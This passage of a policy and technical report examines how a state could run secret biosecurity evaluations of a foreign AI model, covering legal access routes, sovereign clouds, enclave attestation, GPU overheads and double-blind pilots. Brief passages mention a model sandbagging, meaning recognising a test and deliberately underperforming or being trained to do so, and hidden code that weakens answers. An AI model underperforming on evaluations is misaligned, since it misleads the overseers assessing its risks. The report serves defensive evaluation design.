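The US government has defended the CLOUD Act on similar lines since 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presented the Act as help for foreign partners, who had complained that formal requests for legal assistance were too slow for investigations of serious crime. The department's other main argument, as summarised in the law firm Willkie's *DOJ offers guidance on the CLOUD Act* (2019), is that the Act created no new power and confirmed an established principle that a company under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data are stored. The department also calls the Act "encryption neutral", meaning that it gives investigators no new power to make a company decrypt anything.

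Daskal, a former White House security official, largely agrees. She argues that critics have mischaracterised the Act as a surveillance law, when it left the standards and procedures for compelling data unchanged. She also wants Congress to write into law a Justice Department policy meant to give businesses more control over their data.

In a memo dated 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. The memo is not public, but Reuters reviewed it, and EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) relays the Reuters report. Rubio named France's cloud certification, the EU's proposed cloud law and debates in Malaysia, and argued that worries about data access helped justify policies that could disadvantage American companies. He wrote that the Act "should not be conflated with China's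 data access rules". Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026).

Rubio has a point about the two countries' laws. A CLOUD Act warrant requires a judge's approval and a suspected crime, and it can only be used to obtain data. But section 702 is the closer American counterpart to China's intelligence law, so showing that the CLOUD Act is an ordinary criminal justice tool does little to reassure a ministry worried about intelligence collection.

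There is also a commercial dispute. CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) describes an earlier cable that promoted an international privacy forum as part of the campaign against data sovereignty rules. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, writing on michaelgeist.ca (2026), objects that a US report on trade barriers put Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud alongside China's ban on foreign cloud providers, without mentioning that the CLOUD Act had prompted the Canadian plan.

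### Cutting off the service

A state can also use sanctions and export controls to bar a company from serving particular users, which can end a test without revealing any of its questions. The US government used such a power in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals.

European politicians most often cite the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan, which made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services without a licence. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many later accounts, including Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), treat the episode as proof that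 the US government can switch off a service in Europe.

Microsoft disputes part of this, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions. They differ on whether Microsoft acted against the court as an institution, and Microsoft's statement does not make clear who made the final decision. The difference between cutting off an institution and cutting off one official matters less for a testing institute than for Microsoft's reputation. If the United States sanctioned the head of A's institute, an American developer could keep serving the ministry and still have to close the account running the test.

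In a cable of 16 July, Rubio told US diplomats that pausing narrow uses of a technology does not amount to a "kill switch" and that the government has no "magic button". Reuters saw the cable, and The Jerusalem Post published it in *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Rubio is right in the sense that officials have to send an order and a company has to carry it out, but in June Anthropic carried out the order immediately and for every customer.

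In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but probably not in time for evaluators who have only a few days to test a new model.

### Shields

Contracts are the weakest protection. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He added that this had never happened, and that Microsoft examines each request and resists those it considers unfounded. The company had by then promised its European customers that their data would stay in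 Europe, but that promise does not protect them from an order covering any data the company controls, wherever it is stored.

**Customer-held keys.** If A encrypts its questions and keeps the only key on its own hardware, an operator that receives a warrant can hand over only encrypted text. This works well for stored files, such as the question bank before the test and the saved answers afterwards. It doesn't protect the questions during the test, because an ordinary server has to decrypt them. Protecting them at that stage requires chips that keep data encrypted in use. Customer-held keys also don't protect against a sanctions order, and an operator that can't read the files can still delete them.

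**Microsoft's sovereign cloud.** *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several controls that Microsoft announced in October 2026. Under Data Guardian, a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' live systems. Production Touch Ledger records that access in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Customers can also keep the master key to their data on their own hardware. These measures make it harder for an engineer in Seattle to take A's questions secretly. But they don't change who owns Microsoft, so an American court could still order it to hand over any data it can read. The ledger would at best show A that someone had looked. Data Guardian is limited to customers in the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, which include Norway and Switzerland.

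Foundry Local goes much further, because it runs AI models in the customer's own building and can work fully offline. Microsoft can't disclose questions that never reach it. A still depends on Microsoft for the software and its updates, and on a developer willing to let the model run there.

**SecNumCloud.** France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which includes protection against legal demands from outside the EU. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customer data there. No single non-European shareholder may hold more than 24% of the company, and together they may hold no more than 39%. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. These rules address the CLOUD Act more directly than any promise from Microsoft can, because an American court would have little power over a company that Americans don't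 own or run. A certified company could still create a link to US jurisdiction by opening an American office.

SecNumCloud does allow foreign technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a service built on Google's cloud software. French staff operate the service, so a US warrant served on Google should not produce customer data. But an export ban could stop Google from supplying updates, and the service would become less secure each month. The certificate also covers the operator, not the AI model. If a French ministry uses a certified cloud to send its questions to an API in Virginia, the certificate doesn't protect them once they leave France.

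**The Cloud and AI Development Act.** On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide version of this idea, with four levels that public bodies would have to apply when they buy cloud or AI services. Tech Times describes the lower three:

- Level 1 requires storage and processing on infrastructure in the EU. The large American providers already meet it, and it does nothing against the CLOUD Act.
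- Level 2 adds proof of independence from governments outside the EU, and openness about where the software comes from.
- Level 3 requires ownership and control from within the EU, and its criteria extend to the citizenship of staff.

Level 4 is for the most sensitive work. American providers could not qualify for the highest levels while the CLOUD Act applies to them. A testing institute that rented a level 3 cloud to run published weights would be fairly well protected against foreign demands for its test questions. But the proposed rules cover what governments buy, so they may not help when the AI Office uses its legal power to demand access to a developer's own servers. According to EconoTimes, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, aims for the rules to be adopted in the last quarter of 2027 and says the proposal is meant to keep most of the market open to like-minded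 partners.

**Data embassies.** Estonia keeps copies of its most important state registers in a government data centre in Luxembourg, so that the state can keep functioning if an attack disables its systems at home. Embassy law protects a diplomatic mission's archives, but it was unclear whether that protection covered a room of servers, so the two countries signed a treaty in 2017. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's authorities need its consent to enter the space or to search or seize the equipment.

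Saudi Arabia proposed a commercial version of this arrangement in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law. A foreign government could have a "private hub" for its own use, under its own law. In an "extended hub", an operator would serve customers under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", the law of a designated foreign state could govern customers' data, and that state's courts could issue binding orders to the operator.

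These arrangements restrict the host state, which the other shields mostly do not. If A had a data embassy in C, C's police could not lawfully enter and copy the questions. The protection would not bind B, which could still give orders to an operator from B. Estonia's version, where the government controls its own servers, is therefore much stronger than a space run by an American cloud company. A Saudi virtual hub governed by American law would be open to American orders by design. A treaty also can't physically stop C from cutting the power or breaking in, although a break-in would breach international law and A could protest it.

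Developers may like data embassies less. If B's company sent its weights to A's inviolable servers in C and A copied them, C's courts could not send anyone in to stop the copying.

### Who could demand the 400 questions?

Suppose B is the United States, C is Malaysia and the operator is a company from Singapore. Country A, a fourth country, sends its 400 biosecurity questions to the American developer's API. Each of the states below could claim a lawful way to obtain the questions.

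| State | Whom it could order | By what route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The developer | A CLOUD Act warrant in a criminal case, or a section 702 directive for intelligence |
| Malaysia | The operator's local staff | Its own search and seizure powers over a building on its territory |
| Singapore | The operator's head office | An order to a company under its jurisdiction |
| Britain or Australia | The developer | A direct request under its CLOUD Act agreement, in a serious criminal case |

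The agreements in the last row give those two governments direct access to non-Americans' data held by US companies, so British police could in principle request A's questions. In practice, section 702 is the most serious threat on the list, because the developer has the questions in readable form, the directive is secret, and the agencies need only a foreign intelligence purpose. Malaysia and Singapore would be limited to what the operator could read, which may be very little if the developer encrypts its storage and controls its own servers.

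If the developer were Chinese, Beijing could use the National Intelligence Law or the Data Security Law instead of the American legal routes, and A could not expect a court to consider an objection. The United States could still use its own legal routes if an American cloud company were anywhere in the chain.

All these states could still send their orders if the test moved to a sealed machine in Malaysia. The operator would have only encrypted data to give them, as long as the seal holds and no state can force the chip company to help break it.

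If A runs published weights on its own servers with its own staff, no foreign company holds the test questions, so a foreign state can't order one to hand them over. The questions could still be exposed through whoever helped write them. If A hired biologists at an American consultancy and they drafted the questions in an American cloud account, the United States could demand a copy from the cloud company, even though A ran the test on its own servers.

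## How attestation and confidential computing work

Suppose country A and the American developer agree to run A's 400 biosecurity questions on a sealed machine in Malaysia. On an ordinary server, the operator's staff could copy the questions and the weights from memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. A can check the machine's attestation from its own territory before it sends anything secret.

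### One attestation, step by step

Intel, AMD, Amazon and Nvidia each have their own version of attestation, but the order of events is much the same:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine inside the TEE. The processor gives it a new encryption key that the hypervisor never holds, and encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory.
2. The processor hashes the firmware as it loads, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the test program. Each hash goes into a running total, the measurement. After component *c*ₖ loads, the total is *m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A change to any component changes the final value, *m*.
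3. Country A sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The software in the TEE generates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key and passes the public key to the hardware, which signs a message containing the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
5. A checks the signature against the vendor's certificates, compares the measurement with the value it expected and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
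6. Only then does A encrypt its questions with the public key and send them. The developer makes the same checks separately before it releases the key to its encrypted weights.

As a formula, the signature in step 4 is

σ = Sign_AK(*m* ‖ *s* ‖ *n* ‖ *pk*)

where AK is the hardware's attestation key, *m* is the measurement, *n* is the nonce and *pk* is the new public key. The remaining field, *s*, records the machine's security status, such as its firmware version and whether debug mode is on. Each part blocks a different attack:

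| Part | Attack it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| *m* (measurement) | The operator loads a modified test program that copies the questions |
| *s* (status) | The operator runs the right program in debug mode, where outsiders can watch it, or on firmware with a known flaw |
| *n* (nonce) | The operator replays an old attestation from before it changed the software |
| *pk* (public key) | The operator forwards a genuine attestation but swaps in its own key, so that A encrypts the questions to the operator |
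| σ (signature) | Someone without genuine hardware invents the whole message |

None of these parts identifies the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends running a general-purpose loader in the enclave, so that one program can run many models. The weights arrive later as encrypted data, so the measurement would be the same for the developer's best model as for a much weaker one. To show A which model answered, the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and include that hash in the signed message. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a similar system, which adds measurements of the operation it has carried out to the evidence the processor signs.

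The program can protect the answers in the same way. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, had an enclave sign *d* = H(*x*, *r*), a hash of the user's input *x* and the response *r*. To test the system, they altered the program 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every alteration. But their enclave got its answers from GPT-5.1 through an ordinary API, so the attestation covered the program that sent the questions but not the model that answered them. Under that arrangement, A would know no more about the weights than any other API customer.

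In August, Google DeepMind (2026) piloted a double-blind evaluation that sealed both the weights and the questions inside an enclave.

### Four kinds of sealed hardware

The main systems differ in how much they seal off and in whose key the certificates lead back to.

| System | What it seals off | Who vouches for it | What A should know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel | A has to trust all the software inside, including the operating system |
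| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD | As with TDX, but privilege levels can shield a program from the operating system around it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine that communicates only through its host | Amazon | Amazon is also the operator |
| Nvidia's GPU mode | A GPU and its memory | Nvidia | It works only together with a TEE on the main processor, such as TDX or SEV-SNP |

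An older Intel technology, SGX, isolates a single program, which leaves much less software to trust. However, *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX was hard to program for and ran less existing software. TDX and SEV-SNP can run a complete, unmodified system, which is more practical for a large model but gives an auditor more software to review.

Nitro Enclaves suit a test in which A and the developer distrust each other but both trust Amazon. Amazon's hypervisor takes and signs the measurements, so the attestation offers little protection against Amazon or a government that can give it orders. Amazon says it designed the system so that its own staff have no access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside security firm, NCC Group, reviewed that claim in 2023. With TDX or SEV-SNP, one company usually vouches for the processor and another runs the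 data centre. But all four vendors are American, so switching between them won't help much if A's main worry is the US government.

### Joining the processor to the GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU has to hold the weights and questions unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them, and the data reach it over a connection called PCIe, which someone with access to the server could tap. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how Nvidia protects this connection. When the machine starts, the GPU's driver inside the sealed virtual machine and a small controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The virtual machine then encrypts its data and puts them in a staging area in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. An operator watching the staging area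 or the connection sees only encrypted data.

The GPU also needs its own attestation, because the processor's signature doesn't cover it. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key and signs it with the built-in key. In the exchange Schambach and colleagues describe, the verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report. The verifier uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads Nvidia's list of expected measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares each one with the report.

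A can do much of this checking with its own software or leave it to the vendors. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used Intel's attestation tools for the processor and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service for the GPU, a common combination. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the Nvidia service can check the processor and GPU evidence together. If A uses this service, a company in country B decides whether the machine passes. A can avoid relying on that verdict by running its own verifier, but it still gets the expected measurements and the list of revoked certificates from Nvidia.

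Two valid attestations also don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. An operator could pair a genuine report from a sealed processor with one from a GPU somewhere else. *PAL\*M* deals with this by including the GPU's attestation result in the message that the processor signs. A then has one signed record covering both, provided it has checked the program that assembled the record.

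### From one GPU to eight

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so confidential computing was of limited use for testing them while it worked on only one GPU at a time. In 2025, Gu and colleagues had a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs but tested only one, because their setup didn't support confidential computing across several.

That limit has largely gone for models that fit on a single server. Nvidia released a mode for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers that puts all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them inside one sealed virtual machine. This mode leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to save time. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in confidential mode. The newer B200 and B300 servers also support eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic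 between them. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

Spreading a model over several servers is still awkward. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode prevents GPUs from sending data straight to the network, as they usually would. The data must go through the CPU at each end, and the paper does not measure how much time this adds.

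Developers also use chips other than Nvidia's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when the post appeared. A developer might therefore have to move a model to different hardware for a sealed test. The model's answers could then differ slightly from those customers get, even with the same weights.

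### What the protection costs

In measurements published in 2026, confidential computing reduced GPU speed by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google's cloud. Schambach and colleagues tested one H200, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report the result for eight. Asad and Grunseid tested B200s, and Nvidia tested its own B300s.

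| Hardware | Model | Reported overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63%, lowest when handling many requests at once |
| Eight H200s | GLM-5.1 | 6.7% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |

These figures are not fully comparable. Wang and colleagues, for example, divided the lost speed by the slower, confidential speed. As a share of ordinary speed, their losses are about 15% and 17%. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Tinfoil, which hosted the GLM-5.1 test, also have an interest in low figures. But differences in software seem to explain much of the spread. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34–39% with standard software and under 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, though the second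 test used a different model.

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at full speed, and the delay comes from its link to the processor. The processor sends the GPU a stream of small instructions, often hundreds for each step of generating text. Each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each step needed about 185 instructions, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Output fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. The encryption arithmetic took very little of the processor's time.

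Sending the GPU fewer instructions reduces this slowdown. CUDA graphs do this by recording a sequence of instructions once and letting the GPU replay it on a single command. In a synthetic test, they reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the traffic between them causes a separate performance loss, which is greatest when the model writes little after reading a prompt. With eight B200s, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1% for answers of 2,048. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers would therefore lose relatively more performance under confidential computing, unless the model reasons at length first.

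Slower speed is unlikely to be a good reason to refuse a sealed test. A 17% loss of speed would add about three hours to GPT-6.2 Astra's median 15.4-hour run on AISI's hardest network, even if the model's computation took up all of that time.

The benchmarks don't show that confidential computing is secure. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it was, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without enabling Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

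### What a valid attestation proves

If all the checks pass, A can conclude that a processor holding a key certified by the vendor loaded software with measurement *m*, in state *s*, and that this software holds the private key matching *pk*. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the message after A sent its challenge. If the program also adds hashes of the weights, questions and answers, and records them correctly, A can conclude that this model received those questions and gave those answers.

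Attestation can succeed even when the approved software is insecure. Schambach and colleagues describe a sealed virtual machine whose cloud administrator can log in through an ordinary management tool and read whatever is inside. The memory is encrypted and the attestation is genuine, but the approved software lets the administrator in. They propose releasing secrets only to the individual program, after a further attestation, and disabling the functions that copy its memory. Attestation also usually happens only once, at startup, so if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the program, the earlier measurement still looks correct.

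The test itself may also be flawed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that score research proposals, and states that attestation can't show whether a score is fair or scientifically correct. If A's 400 questions are too easy, or the model recognises a test and performs below its ability, A will get a misleading score with a valid signature.

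The signature doesn't show whether anyone has opened the hardware. A processor with a probe attached to its memory can sign the same message as an untouched one. Gu and colleagues note that the protection isn't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as removing a chip's packaging to reach the connections inside. The protection also doesn't guarantee availability, so the operator in Malaysia can still switch the machine off.

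### Why A needs the source code

A measurement is a long number. If the developer tells A which number to expect and the machine returns that number, A knows only that the developer's chosen program ran. That program could still contain a line that copies every question or weakens answers about viruses.

A therefore needs to read the source code, the version that programmers write. But the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiles the code could add something that isn't in the source. To rule this out, A has to compile the source itself and get the same measurement. Ordinary compilation often gives a different measurement even when everyone is honest, because the compiled file can include the time of compilation, the names of folders on the programmer's computer or a slightly different version of a library. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles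 the same source gets an identical file.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic split the work into three stages: compiling the program, packing it together with the other software it needs, and turning the package into an enclave image. All three have to be reproducible. The developer, the operator and A can then each build their own copy and compare it with the one that runs, so it doesn't matter who supplies that one. Without a reproducible build, A could use specialised tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on a version that an independent group has checked.

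The source code also has to be short enough to read. An enclave image may include an operating system, Python and hundreds of libraries, any of which could leak the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. The tools that build the image need checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that build tools for Intel's enclaves had come from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

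Even if A can rebuild the whole test program, it can't rebuild all the software underneath. The security firm CENSUS, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, tested TDX with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud and found that attestation worked as intended, but that the measurement included firmware whose source code was not available. Much of Nvidia's GPU firmware is also closed-source. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two security processors on the GPU produces the attestation, because an Nvidia talk named one and the company's patents named the other. For these parts, A can confirm that the firmware is the version the vendor approved, but it has to trust the vendor about what that version does.

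## Audits run inside sealed hardware

Chip makers designed attestation for a customer who distrusts a cloud company. A safety test has two such customers, and Country A also wants to hide its questions from the developer, while the developer wants to hide its model weights from Country A. Both must therefore approve the program that will use the questions and weights before either sends anything. Researchers have tried this in four experiments since 2024. The earliest used a toy model and five rows of public data, and the latest used a commercial model and a government's secret prompts.

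### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data its users can't see, ran the 2024 experiment with staff from AISI and Anthropic. None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio for AISI's confidential questions. The enclave was a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

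The experiment mainly tested the approval process. Each side shared a mock asset, made-up material in the same format as the real asset. A researcher could write the test using the mocks and submit it with rules for what the program could read and release and how it could run. After both sides had reviewed and signed the code, the enclave fetched the real model and questions, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

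In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the whole process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest working out and approving what to run. The test used five rows, too few to show how a real evaluation would perform, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but the owner of a closed model would probably object.

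### A public record of each audit

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a public record that later users could check. Their method, developed at the University of Cambridge, has three stages, each in a newly started enclave:

1. **Prepare.** The developer uploads its encrypted model. The enclave compresses it, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other. The developer can skip this stage if the full model fits in the enclave used for the audit.
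2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted test program and questions. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It releases one aggregated result, and the enclave posts a signed record of the audit to a public log.
3. **Inference.** The developer loads the model into another enclave to serve customers, and that enclave compares the model's hash with the public record.

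In simplified form, the record from the audit stage is

Sign_AK(*m* ‖ H(*W*) ‖ H(*T*) ‖ *R*)

where *W* is the file of weights, *T* is the test program with its questions, and *R* is the result. As before, *m* is the measurement of the enclave's software. Anyone can see that the file with hash H(*W*) got result *R* on the test with hash H(*T*), without seeing the weights or the questions.

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor, so they chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same tests on unsealed machines.

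| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7, but in their table that is the cost of the ordinary four-core processor relative to the GPU. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a GPU. Sealing slowed the four-core run by only about 10%, but it doubled the price, mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice as large and could use only half its cores for the enclave.

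If each answer to A's 400 questions were 500 tokens long, the whole test would produce 200,000 tokens. Generating them in the Cambridge enclave would cost $11.60 and take about 30 hours, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU. Any government could afford that, but the prototype could hold only a small, compressed model, which was the real obstacle.

Compression also weakens the evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In a separate comparison, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit version 57.5%, counting only readable answers. They gave 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, too few to show a difference between them. These differences are small, but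 a test for dangerous knowledge would probably make the full model look safer than it is, because the compressed model could have lost some knowledge of, for example, virology.

GPUs with a confidential mode mostly remove the need to compress. The Cambridge team expected them to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, and the overhead in measurements published in 2026 was far lower.

### Looking inside a large model

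A model may answer A's questions wrongly even when it knows the right answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, argues that evaluators need to see a model's internal computations to reliably detect suppressed capabilities or hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried and failed to remove. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate risk assessments and suggest using it where privacy tools can support it.

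*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators a fixed set of measurements instead of access to the weights. They could read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) or change them to see how the answer changes. They could also see which specialised parts of the network handle a question, and calculate which words in the prompt affect the answer most. A filter would limit what left the enclave.

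Pour Demain tried part of this in the test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs, which used enclave software from the company Tinfoil. To read the activations, it used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work with Tinfoil, reported an overhead of 33–38%. In their breakdown, the GLM-5.1 figure is 33.4%, and the higher figure comes from a separate set of timings:

| How the model ran | Unsealed | Sealed | Increase |
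| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normally, with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without CUDA graphs, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

This overhead arises because vllm-lens turns off CUDA graphs. The tool copies activations using small pieces of Python code that run as each layer of the network finishes. CUDA graphs replay only GPU instructions and would skip that code, but turning them off brings back the delay at the encrypted link. Disabling CUDA graphs without using vllm-lens produced almost the same overhead, so the copying itself adds little.

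These percentages understate the total slowdown A would face when looking inside a model, because they compare sealed and unsealed runs of the same slow method. Inspection slowed the unsealed machine by a factor of about 3.5. With sealing as well, a run took almost five times as long as a normal one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off CUDA graphs only for the layers under inspection, which should reduce both slowdowns. The slowdown is tolerable for 400 questions. Pour Demain has shown that the engineering can work on a very large model, GLM-5.1, but that model's weights are public, so Pour Demain didn't have to persuade a developer to allow the inspection.

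### Singapore's secret prompts

In August 2026, two evaluators tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Singapore's test is the closest real example of what country A wants to do.

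Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the method to an exam where nobody has seen the questions in advance. MLCommons supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Isaac, Messing and Lum are mainly concerned that a model trained on the questions will score too high. A test for dangerous abilities has the opposite problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to underperform on them.

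Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the protocol in seven steps. For country A's 400 questions, they would go like this:

1. A and the developer agree to run the test. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and A prepares its questions and scoring program.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The launcher's only special power is to switch the machine off.
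3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the developer uploads a mock model and A writes its program against it.
5. Both sides upload their real material and code. Either may black out passages of code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it or refuses.
7. With both approvals, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed on, or to both.

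The blacked-out passages are difficult because A has to approve code that it can't read. Trask and colleagues' approach relies on a model's code being made up of calls to standard functions in public libraries such as PyTorch. The developer can hide how it combines these functions, while the enclave checks that the hidden passages call only functions on an approved list. No function on the list can send data over a network, so the hidden code can't copy A's questions to the developer.

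Sealed hardware protects the questions better than it protects the score. Hidden code that only does arithmetic could still detect a question about viruses and weaken the answer. To rule this out, A or an expert whom both sides trust would need to read the code.

In the Gemini test, Google couldn't meet the weaker standard. Its code used proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones was too much work for the pilot, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything. AVERI knew and accepted this. The enclave's operating system is open source and outsiders have validated its build process, but the evaluators couldn't reproduce the system from source because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

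These exceptions matter because Google also owned the cloud. In Trask and colleagues' threat model, a cloud company can cheat only by colluding with the chip maker. That reassures A when the cloud company has no stake in the test. Here, Google ran the machines, wrote the code that nobody else could fully read, and checked the evidence that the machines were sealed. A false report from its verification service might have deceived the evaluators without help from Intel or Nvidia. Nothing suggests this happened, and Google would have risked a great deal to see some prompts for a small model. But a government testing for biological weapons knowledge should probably insist on a different cloud company and on doing its own verification of the attestation.

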